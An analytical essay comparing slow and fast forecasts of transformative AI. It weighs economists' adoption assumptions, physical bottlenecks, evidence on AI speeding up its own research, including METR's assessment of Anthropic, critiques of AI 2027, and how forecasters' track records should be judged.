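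The economists' assumptions about adoption mostly explain their forecasts. They were told that the survey's scenarios described AI's abilities, and that rules, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into firms could delay its use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that many cited the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. Others pointed to wars, ageing populations and the years it takes to build power plants, chip supply and data centres. Some doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has ever sustained it.

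Many of the economists started from the assumption that diffusion will be slow, so the 3.5% is not independent evidence for it. They may still be right, but anyone who rejects the comparison with electricity has little reason to accept the number. The sample is also limited, since only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey, and the economists who took part were younger and less cited than those invited.

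Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two groups disagree largely because economists treat bottlenecks as serious constraints. This fits the survey's finding that whether AI progress was rapid accounted for only about 5% of the variation in experts' growth forecasts for 2050, although the figure is low partly because most of the experts thought rapid progress unlikely.

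### Self-driving cars

In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert, and the best entry covered seven. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, which opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

Waymo grew slowly for several years and then very fast. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, with a fleet of about 3,000 cars. By September the service covered 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

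Waymo's service is still tiny, at half a million rides a week. That is 26 million a year, or about 0.2% of the 13.5 billion trips Uber counted worldwide in 2025. If rides kept growing tenfold every 22 months, they would match Uber's 2025 total in about five years, but nobody knows whether that growth will continue. Hubbard (2026) finds in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that California rides reached a record 1.53 million in September after a sluggish summer, and that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives there carry no passenger.

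Road testing accounts for part of the long wait for driverless cars. In the US, about 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven. If a driverless car had the same death rate r, the chance of covering n miles without a death would be e^(−rn), which falls below 5% once rn reaches 3. A company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with reasonable confidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would take more than 11 years to drive that far, while 3,000 cars would take under five months.

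The number of miles needed is a fact of nature, but how long it takes to drive them depends on money and law. A company needs cash for thousands of cars, and regulators have to allow them on the road before the evidence is complete. Regulators can also withdraw permission, as California did in October 2023 when it suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service the following year. As Scott Alexander argued, the amount of driving that the software needs to learn from is only a limit of present methods.

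### Drug trials

A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from the first idea to approval. AI mostly shortens the early stages, in which researchers choose a biological target and design a molecule to act on it. Insilico Medicine says its AI helped it get from a target to a candidate drug for a lung disease in about 18 months. When results from a 71-patient trial appeared in 2025, the drug had been in human testing for over three years, and larger trials were still to come.

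Some of the time in trials is fixed by biology. Nobody can learn in one year whether a drug prevents relapses that happen after five, unless an earlier sign reliably predicts them. But much of it depends on how many patients take part and how well the drug works. To have a 90% chance of detecting a drug's benefit, a trial of a heart drug needs to record about

42 / (ln h)²

heart attacks, where h is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it. A drug that cuts the risk by 20% needs about 840. If 2% of untreated patients have a heart attack each year, a trial with 10,000 patients takes nearly five years, and one with 20,000 takes a little over two. A drug that halves the risk needs only about 90 heart attacks, which 10,000 patients would have in seven months. If AI finds much better drugs, some trials will get shorter without any change in the rules.

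Covid vaccines showed that much of the usual delay comes from money and procedure. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December. Governments paid for production before the trial results were in, companies overlapped stages of testing, and infections were common enough for large trials to record the necessary cases quickly. Most diseases lack these advantages, and trials for a slow-moving illness such as Alzheimer's would take much longer even with unlimited money.

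Better prediction could also reduce the number of trials needed for each new drug. About one in ten drugs that enter human testing is approved. If AI could pick candidates well enough to raise that to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many new drugs, though each would spend as long in testing as before.

Replacing trials with predictions is much harder to justify, because researchers need trials to find out whether the predictions are right. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. A trial then found that patients who took either of two of these drugs died more often than those on a placebo. Regulators and the public have good reason to remember such cases, and may keep demanding trials long after AI's predictions become accurate. But lawmakers do sometimes relax the rules,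 as the US Congress did in 2022 when it dropped its requirement that companies test drugs on animals before people.

### Robots, chips and electricity

| Resource | Recent growth | Example of a lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 542,000 installed in 2024, more than double the number ten years earlier | Under a year for Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, a comparable kind of plant |
| AI chips | Total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubled about every ten months from 2019 to 2024 | Over three years for TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona |
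| Electricity | World demand rose about 4% in 2024 and US demand about 2% | Nearly five years from grid application to operation for a typical US power project finished in 2023 |

Suppose a transformed economy needed 100 million new robots a year, slightly more than the number of cars and trucks the world now makes. Robot makers would take nearly 60 years to reach that output at the past decade's growth rate, but seven and a half years if they doubled production every year. Very fast growth is possible when a government treats it as urgent. American factories increased aircraft production from a few thousand in 1939 to about 96,000 in 1944. Robot makers have had no comparable reason to expand because present robots can do too few jobs. Their past growth rate therefore reflects weak demand as well as limits on supply, so it is a poor guide to how fast production would grow if robots became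 much more useful.

Chip supply is harder to speed up with money alone. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it sold only 44 of them in 2024. To make more, its suppliers would have to expand too. But the time needed to build a chip factory depends heavily on local rules and experience, and building one in Taiwan takes roughly half as long as in the US.

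Much of the delay in getting electricity to data centres is administrative. A power plant can wait years for permission to connect to the grid, but a data centre developer can avoid the queue by generating power on site. Elon Musk's company xAI opened its first large data centre in Memphis in 2024 after about four months of work, using gas turbines next to the building. Other companies have since copied the idea, creating long waiting lists for turbines. Building more turbine factories would shorten the lists within years rather than decades.

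None of these delays necessarily holds up work that people do entirely on computers. AI that replaces translators or accountants needs chips and electricity, but not robots or drug trials. AI research is also mostly computer work, though its experiments need a lot of computation. In the table of weak links, making all computer-based work free raises output by about 20% if the elasticity σ is 0.3 and by 50% if it is 0.5, but more than triples it if σ is 0.75. A forecaster who expects physical limits to delay transformative AI until 2045 is therefore also assuming that σ is low.

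## The expectation that AI will speed up its own development only modestly

Physical limits hold AI research back less than most other work, so AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop better ones, could come early. If it sped up research greatly, it would weaken several of the arguments above. For example, if researchers would otherwise need twenty years to supply a missing ability, or to learn how to train models on far less text, doubling their pace would cut that to ten.

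In the invented example of four obstacles, all four shared the premise that AI would not soon do most AI research. If that premise is 80% likely, there is a 75% chance that at least one obstacle holds. If the premise is only 50% likely, that chance drops to 47%. Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on this premise, because the bottlenecks they describe lie mostly outside AI.

A forecast of slow progress could also prove wrong even without an intelligence explosion. A single, lasting doubling of the pace of research would halve the wait for every advance that depends on it.

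### Lambert's frictions

AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in his 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement* that AI is improving itself, but that some of the gains are lost in the process. Runaway improvement would require models that keep producing better models, gains that grow with each round, and no loss of efficiency along the way. He expects friction to undermine all three, so that progress will look more linear than exponential.

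He thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow to speed up AI development much. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a fixed test, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without spoiling any of them. During his doctorate, people were excited about AutoML, software that searched for better network designs, but it never changed his job. This limit will last only if future systems stay poor at pursuing many goals at once. AutoML is weak evidence that they will, since it couldn't read a paper or write the code for an experiment.

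Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* replies that ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which is work Claude does well. This is a good answer if present methods are enough, but a weaker one if transformative AI needs breakthroughs like continual learning or world models, which Lambert argues faster routine work may not bring.

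His next friction is that extra agents add less and less. One person can usefully direct three or four of them, a few people can manage 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s),

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If AI makes 80% of research instant, the whole goes five times as fast. So the law alone doesn't make the effect modest. To cap the speed-up at two, half the work has to stay at its old speed, which assumes that AI won't learn to choose tasks and supervise other agents. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in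 August 2026. If 3,000 people were directing them, that would be ten each, so the number doesn't refute Lambert.

An organisation's leaders also decide which projects get its limited computation, and Lambert doubts they will give billions of dollars' worth to AI systems running experiments on their own. This assumes that people keep control of budgets, which is likely. But managers who approve good proposals quickly barely delay the work, and Lambert doesn't call this friction substantial.

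This expectation rests on what Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called the complexity brake, the idea that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder the next advance becomes. Lambert quotes a passage that supports this with patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. But patents are a poor measure of progress, since productivity in American factories grew much faster in the 1920s. The brake also slows progress only if problems get harder faster than AI gets better at solving them.

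Lambert argues against a sudden takeoff, but he still expects a year or more of rapid progress. He thinks AI could soon meet the popular standard for AGI, a drop-in replacement for most remote workers.

### Whether more thinking can replace more computation

If AI can do a researcher's thinking, a company can have as many researchers as its chips will run, but testing their ideas also takes chips. How much the extra thinking helps depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, this time between thinking and computation. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computation by choosing and designing experiments better. If σ is near 0, every idea needs its own experiment, and extra ideas have to wait until chips are free to test them.

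Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computation from 2014 to 2024. They got 2.58 by one method and −0.10 by another. In theory σ can't be negative, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two methods disagree because they measure computation differently. Over that decade, a unit of computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it. Buyers do that when the cheaper thing can replace the more expensive one, which gives the high estimate. But the biggest models were also growing, so the price of a nearly full-size experiment rose faster than wages. When computation is measured in such experiments, the companies were spending a growing share on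 something that was getting more expensive, as people do when they can't manage without it, which gives the estimate near zero.

The data can't settle which estimate is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used about nine times as much as its final training runs in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates are unaffected, but if it changed over time, both could be wrong. The low one could be far off, because assuming a fixed ratio amounts to holding the number of full-size experiments constant. The high estimate also depends on how the price of computation is calculated, and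 falls from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu use another method.

Anyone who expects a shortage of computation to hold back AI research also assumes that AI won't get much better at learning from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests.

A strict limit would also leave progress tied to the supply of chips, which has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. That would prevent an explosion, but progress could still be as fast as it has been recently.

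### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any additional people or chips. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, and the model helps researchers find still better algorithms. In their September 2026 paper, acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × extra research per unit of capability × extra capability from better algorithms > 1.

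One estimate puts the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent on improving them had both been growing about threefold a year. If capability is measured on the ECI, the last of the three numbers is about 6.5. The middle number, the gain in AI research productivity from each additional ECI point, then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham's group roughly calculated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to programmers was still in doubt. Anthropic's researchers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, and the group thinks fourfold is very likely too high. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

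So the loop was not yet strong enough, though the group thinks it is getting stronger. They say they have almost no direct evidence on the middle number, and their figure for algorithms dates from 2024. The result therefore describes one point in time and does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the next few years.

Their models also allow for acceleration that starts and then fades, much as Lambert expects. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one, the total cost can fall by at most half. AI might also get much better at tasks a computer can check, including optimising code, while improving slowly at everything else.

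The length of each round of improvement also matters, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) emphasises. If every new model doubles the speed of research but still takes six months to build, research speed doubles every six months. This is very fast but still ordinary exponential growth, and it becomes explosive only if the rounds get shorter.

### What AI companies say about their own research

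Most figures on AI's share of AI research come from the companies that sell it.

| Self-reported figure | Qualification |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026 | People still direct and review the work |
| Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
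| Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic's own models did the rating, and no area was fully autonomous |
| OpenAI had built an "automated research intern" by September 2026 | It does well-defined tasks of a few days, and people set the priorities |

(Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises.)

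None of these figures measures how much faster the models improve. Code can be written faster than people can review it, and Anthropic says this has happened.

Some of Anthropic's tests come closer to measuring judgement. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 cases where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

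In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the performance gap that Anthropic was measuring, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. Humans chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Lambert would expect both the high score and the difficulty transferring it.

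Independent evidence is scarcer and less favourable. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both resulting studies. Two cases are a very small sample, and newer models have come out since, but tests with a single score don't capture this sort of judgement. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, sees no upward trend in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, found no public evidence that an improved system is better at making the next improvement, which is what a runaway loop requires.

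### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

All of that came before METR published the best evidence so far, in November 2026. Anthropic has set a warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold.

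METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on staff interviews and internal test scores, including those of unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main result was that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

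This doesn't contradict Cunningham, who also works at METR. His paper is about whether acceleration would continue with a fixed number of people and chips, whereas Anthropic was still adding computing power.

Employees using the best internal model said they were, on average, about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the overall pace of progress has not quite doubled. Lambert's frictions would produce such a gap. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, interprets it in a more alarming way, arguing that because AI speeds up only the research work and supplies no additional chips, it must already have sped up that work by far more than double to double overall progress.

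The two readings differ on whether AI's share of the process will grow. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes 46% of the process twelve times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole process runs about 1.7 times as fast. That is roughly AI's part of the measured gain, though the match is loose because the twelvefold figure is a recent self-report and 1.9 is an average over a year. Making that 46% instant would raise the total only to about 1.85, so Anthropic has already had most of the benefit if the share stays fixed. If AI starts to take over the other 54%, most of the benefit is still to come. METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead, which suggests that AI's share can keep growing, but Anthropic redacted much of the analysis behind that judgement.

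METR's result is less firm than the headlines suggested. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Zvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump in spring 2026 and no lasting change of pace. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) adds that METR has close ties to the industry and that its report came out shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised the company's own analysis (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid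 Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Even so, the finding is evidence against confident predictions that the effect would be small. Zvi reports that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A few days after the report, Claude Fable 5.2 came out almost five months ahead of the industry's trend on the ECI. That is only one model, but outsiders can check its score.

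### What would count against each side

The expectation of a modest effect would look wrong if outside researchers found a similar doubling at a second company, or if Anthropic's pace kept rising while its supply of chips grew no faster than before. It would also look wrong if a new model made AI research at least 15% more productive for every ECI point it gained, measured by something more reliable than a staff poll. If researchers began to accept AI-run studies of their own questions, that would also count against it, because Lambert's argument depends most on judgement.

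People who expect runaway progress should lose confidence if automation keeps rising but the pace of progress doesn't. If Claude leads 60% of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027 and the models are still improving at twice the old rate, or have slowed back towards the old rate, that would be strong evidence for lossy self-improvement. Large gains in coding and mathematics, with little change in work that only people can judge, would also count against runaway progress, at least as a forecast for the whole economy.

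Some slow forecasts could hold even after a lasting doubling in the pace of AI research. If research alone determined the date, transformative AI due in 2060 would arrive in about 2043, and if it were due in 2045, it would arrive in about 2036. Someone who still expects 2060 after a doubling has to argue either that the doubling won't last or that most of the delay comes from things other than research.

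## Whether slow and fast forecasts are held to the same standard

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the team behind AI 2027 changed its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, at some point in 2027 a company would probably rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast dates were the earliest on the team, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

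That is a large change to base mainly on one assessment of one company. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, points out that METR introduced its figure for AI's share of the acceleration with the words "We guess". But anyone can look up what the team believed in August, what it believes now and which evidence changed its mind, and few slow forecasts come with such a record.

### The critique of AI 2027

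The AI 2027 team published its month-by-month scenario in April 2025 with research appendices and a simulation that anyone could run. The simulation estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, the team's term for an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The team never expected every detail of the scenario to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI systems develop in the story.

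A computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the model and its code in detail. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objects most to the curve that received about 40% of the probability. On that curve the time horizon keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, so even infinitely many doublings take only

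4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting length. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most common date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

Such a curve could be a fair approximation over a short period, as titotal grants, but METR's 11 data points can't establish it. He fitted two curves to them about equally well, one giving an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

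He also found that the team had fitted a curve to scores on a machine-learning test but hadn't used it in the simulation, where the forecasters entered their own dates instead. He first called the write-up false on this point, then apologised when he found the dates in one of its tables.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, withdrew one of their arguments for an accelerating trend and promised to explain the model more clearly. They still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They argued that a forecast has to include important factors even when there are no data on them, and that their model was the least bad one available. Lifland's revised version had medians of 2029 and 2030. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* defends the team on one point, arguing that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

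titotal declined to offer a forecast of his own because it would also be shaky. That is reasonable, since a critic can show that a model is bad without having a better one. But he also says he is confident that a "software-only singularity", runaway improvement without extra chips, won't work. He gives no model for this, so nobody can check it as thoroughly as he checked AI 2027.

### How the team graded itself

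AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. AI 2027 had predicted a score of 85% on a coding test by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. A simple average over all the predictions would have given 75%, but AI Futures Project preferred the lower figure because nearly half the predictions were about computing power.

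The team gave these grades itself, on predictions it had chosen to make. In the team's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows which horizon would mean that AI can replace programmers. By then they put actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group objects that several newspapers exaggerated the delay by comparing its old estimate of the most likely year with its new median. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely single year and still put half the probability after 2030, so the two numbers can differ by years even when the forecast hasn't changed.

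### What slow forecasters have published

Several people who forecast slow progress or adoption have also made claims that others can check. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a probability for each of their ten steps, and Acemoglu published his formula and every input. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted limits to AI's forecasting and persuasion, and in a joint statement with the AI 2027 team they described what would prove them wrong. Marcus scores his predictions every year, and one of his predictions for 2026 is that he will do less well than in 2025.

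Unlike the AI 2027 team, none of the slow forecasters seems to have combined dated probabilities, regular revisions and a graded record, partly because a forecast about 2050 leaves little to grade in 2026. Suppose a fast forecaster gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving each year and a slow forecaster gives it 1%. A reader who starts out trusting them equally should be 55% confident in the slow one after one year without transformative AI, and 74% confident after five. Slow forecasters could be graded sooner if they published what they expect by 2028, such as how much legal work agents will do without help or how fast AI research will be going.

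### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

Two findings from the summer of 2025 gave the slow view a lot of support. METR asked 16 experienced developers to list 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to METR's summary, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Dubach, in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, stresses that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

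Random assignment makes METR's study better evidence than a survey. But METR tested 16 people who knew their projects well, using early-2025 tools, and makes no claims in its summary about beginners, new projects or later tools.

METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025.

| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
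| 10 of the same people, in the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new people, in the second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put others off.

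A trial understates the benefit of AI if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose AI halves the time for 40 out of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60, saving 20% overall. If developers withhold half of the 40, the trial will show a saving of only 12.5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found signs of this pattern in METR's data, with a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially.

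METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, so the 19% slowdown is poor evidence about the AI of late 2026. METR also says its later trial is very weak evidence of how large the speedup was, and *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects people who announced that METR had found an 18% boost. The developers' mistaken belief in 2025 is still useful evidence, because it is a reason to doubt other self-reports, including the estimate by Anthropic's employees that AI makes them twelve times as productive.

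### The claim that 95% of company pilots fail

In July 2025 MIT NANDA, a group linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in *The GenAI Divide* that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Law Gazette wrote that people credited the study with wiping a trillion dollars off AI stocks within a week.

The MIT group reviewed over 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences, according to Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025). This wasn't a random sample of companies. If the 5% success rate came from the 52 organisations alone, it would represent two or three of them. Even a random sample of 52 organisations would be compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 15%.

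It is also unclear what the 95% refers to. The summary says that 95% of organisations get zero return, but also that 5% of pilots earn millions while most of the rest have no measurable effect on profit and loss. An organisation can run several pilots, and a pilot can have benefits that nobody has measured. The research lasted six months, which is short for a technology that may first require firms to reorganise.

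Fortune (2025) reports that the same study found that workers at more than 90% of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had paid subscriptions. The 95% figure does not measure the value of this use outside official projects.

*MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* argues that the MIT study gives no credible support for its conclusions. Sukhareva finds the method sound but seriously limited, and notes that the study promotes the kind of shared standard for AI agents that NANDA itself is developing. The MIT researchers blamed tools that don't learn from experience or fit into existing work, and did not claim that AI is useless. Their finding therefore supports a claim about the official AI projects of early 2025, but is weak evidence about the next twenty years.

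### A misleading graph on the fast side

AI 2027's supporters shared a graph in which METR's time horizons rose along a steepening curve. Scott Alexander called the curve "AI 2027's prediction", and Kokotajlo said a new model's result was consistent with it, though it was too early to tell. titotal found that the curve didn't come from the team's model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The first version of the graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fitted the curve less well, and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with twice its real horizon.

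Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough idea, and the team apologised. The curve affected how people judged the forecast, because anyone who compared new results with the graph was testing a prediction that did not come from the model. By the team's later grading, time horizons in 2025 grew at 66% of the pace on the graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027.

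### Track records in both directions

In a survey, 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median predictions for the year with what happened.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
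| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were roughly right about test scores but greatly underestimated revenue, partly because the starting figure was outdated. Those who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than the rest, but the difference could easily be chance. Predicting next year's test scores well is therefore weak evidence that either side is right about when human-level AI will arrive.

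Ajeya Cotra, who came third, writes in Planned Obsolescence that she was too optimistic about most of the tests and much too pessimistic about revenue. Her median forecast for the best ECI score at the end of 2026 was 169, which Claude Fable 5.2 passed seven weeks before the year ended.

Experts have also badly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. On Metaculus, the median forecast date for a "weakly general" AI moved more than ten years earlier during 2022, to the late 2020s. It was about 2026 in the spring of 2023, then moved later by a year or more.

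Many forecasts of fast progress have also been wrong. Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists by 2021, and it did not. Carmakers missed their target dates for driverless cars, and the AGI that Elon Musk predicted for 2025 did not arrive. Anthropic has predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that this would be proved clearly wrong by the middle of that year.

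A list of misses is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy unless it also includes the hits. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A reader could accurately quote only the hits or only the misses, depending on whether they wanted to praise or criticize it. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades the main predictions of a well-known 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027. Three were on track, one was clearly wrong and four were still undecided, so even a list of both hits and misses would leave out half of them.

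Timing also distorts lists of failed forecasts. A prediction of AGI by 2025 can fail in 2025, but a prediction that AGI is forty years away can fail early only if AGI arrives sooner. Until then, these lists will contain mostly fast forecasts, even if the slow ones are just as bad. The METR trial, the 95% claim and the AI 2027 graph are selected examples too, so they can't show which side is generally more careless.

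### Who has to prove what

People who want a higher standard for fast forecasts often say that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. In terms of probability,

odds after the evidence = odds before × how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true.

Less probable claims do need stronger evidence, but that rule doesn't determine how probable a claim is to begin with. To reach 50%, someone who starts at 1% needs evidence that is 99 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, while someone who starts at 20% needs evidence that is only four times more likely.

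Base rates are the usual way to choose one. AI research has gone about 70 years without producing human-level AI. For n failures in a row, Laplace's rule gives the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts as

m / (n + m + 1).

If each year counts as an attempt, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or 12%. But progress may depend more on computation than on time. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown tenfold about 20 times since the late 1950s, and fourfold annual growth for ten more years would add six more tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase counts as an attempt, the chance is 6/27, or 22%.

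Economic history also supports different forecasts depending on which period is used. The 3% ceiling on growth per person suggests that growth will stay slow, but growth has sped up enormously over several thousand years, which suggests that it could do so again. Deciding which past cases resemble AI is already part of the argument, so anyone who uses a base rate to predict slow progress has to defend that decision.

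Forecasters' incentives are another reason for distrust, but they are a reason to check both slow and fast forecasts. AI companies raise money by promising rapid progress, so it makes sense to want outside checks on the figures they publish about themselves. On the other side, NANDA had a standard to promote, and commentators can build an audience by calling AI overhyped.

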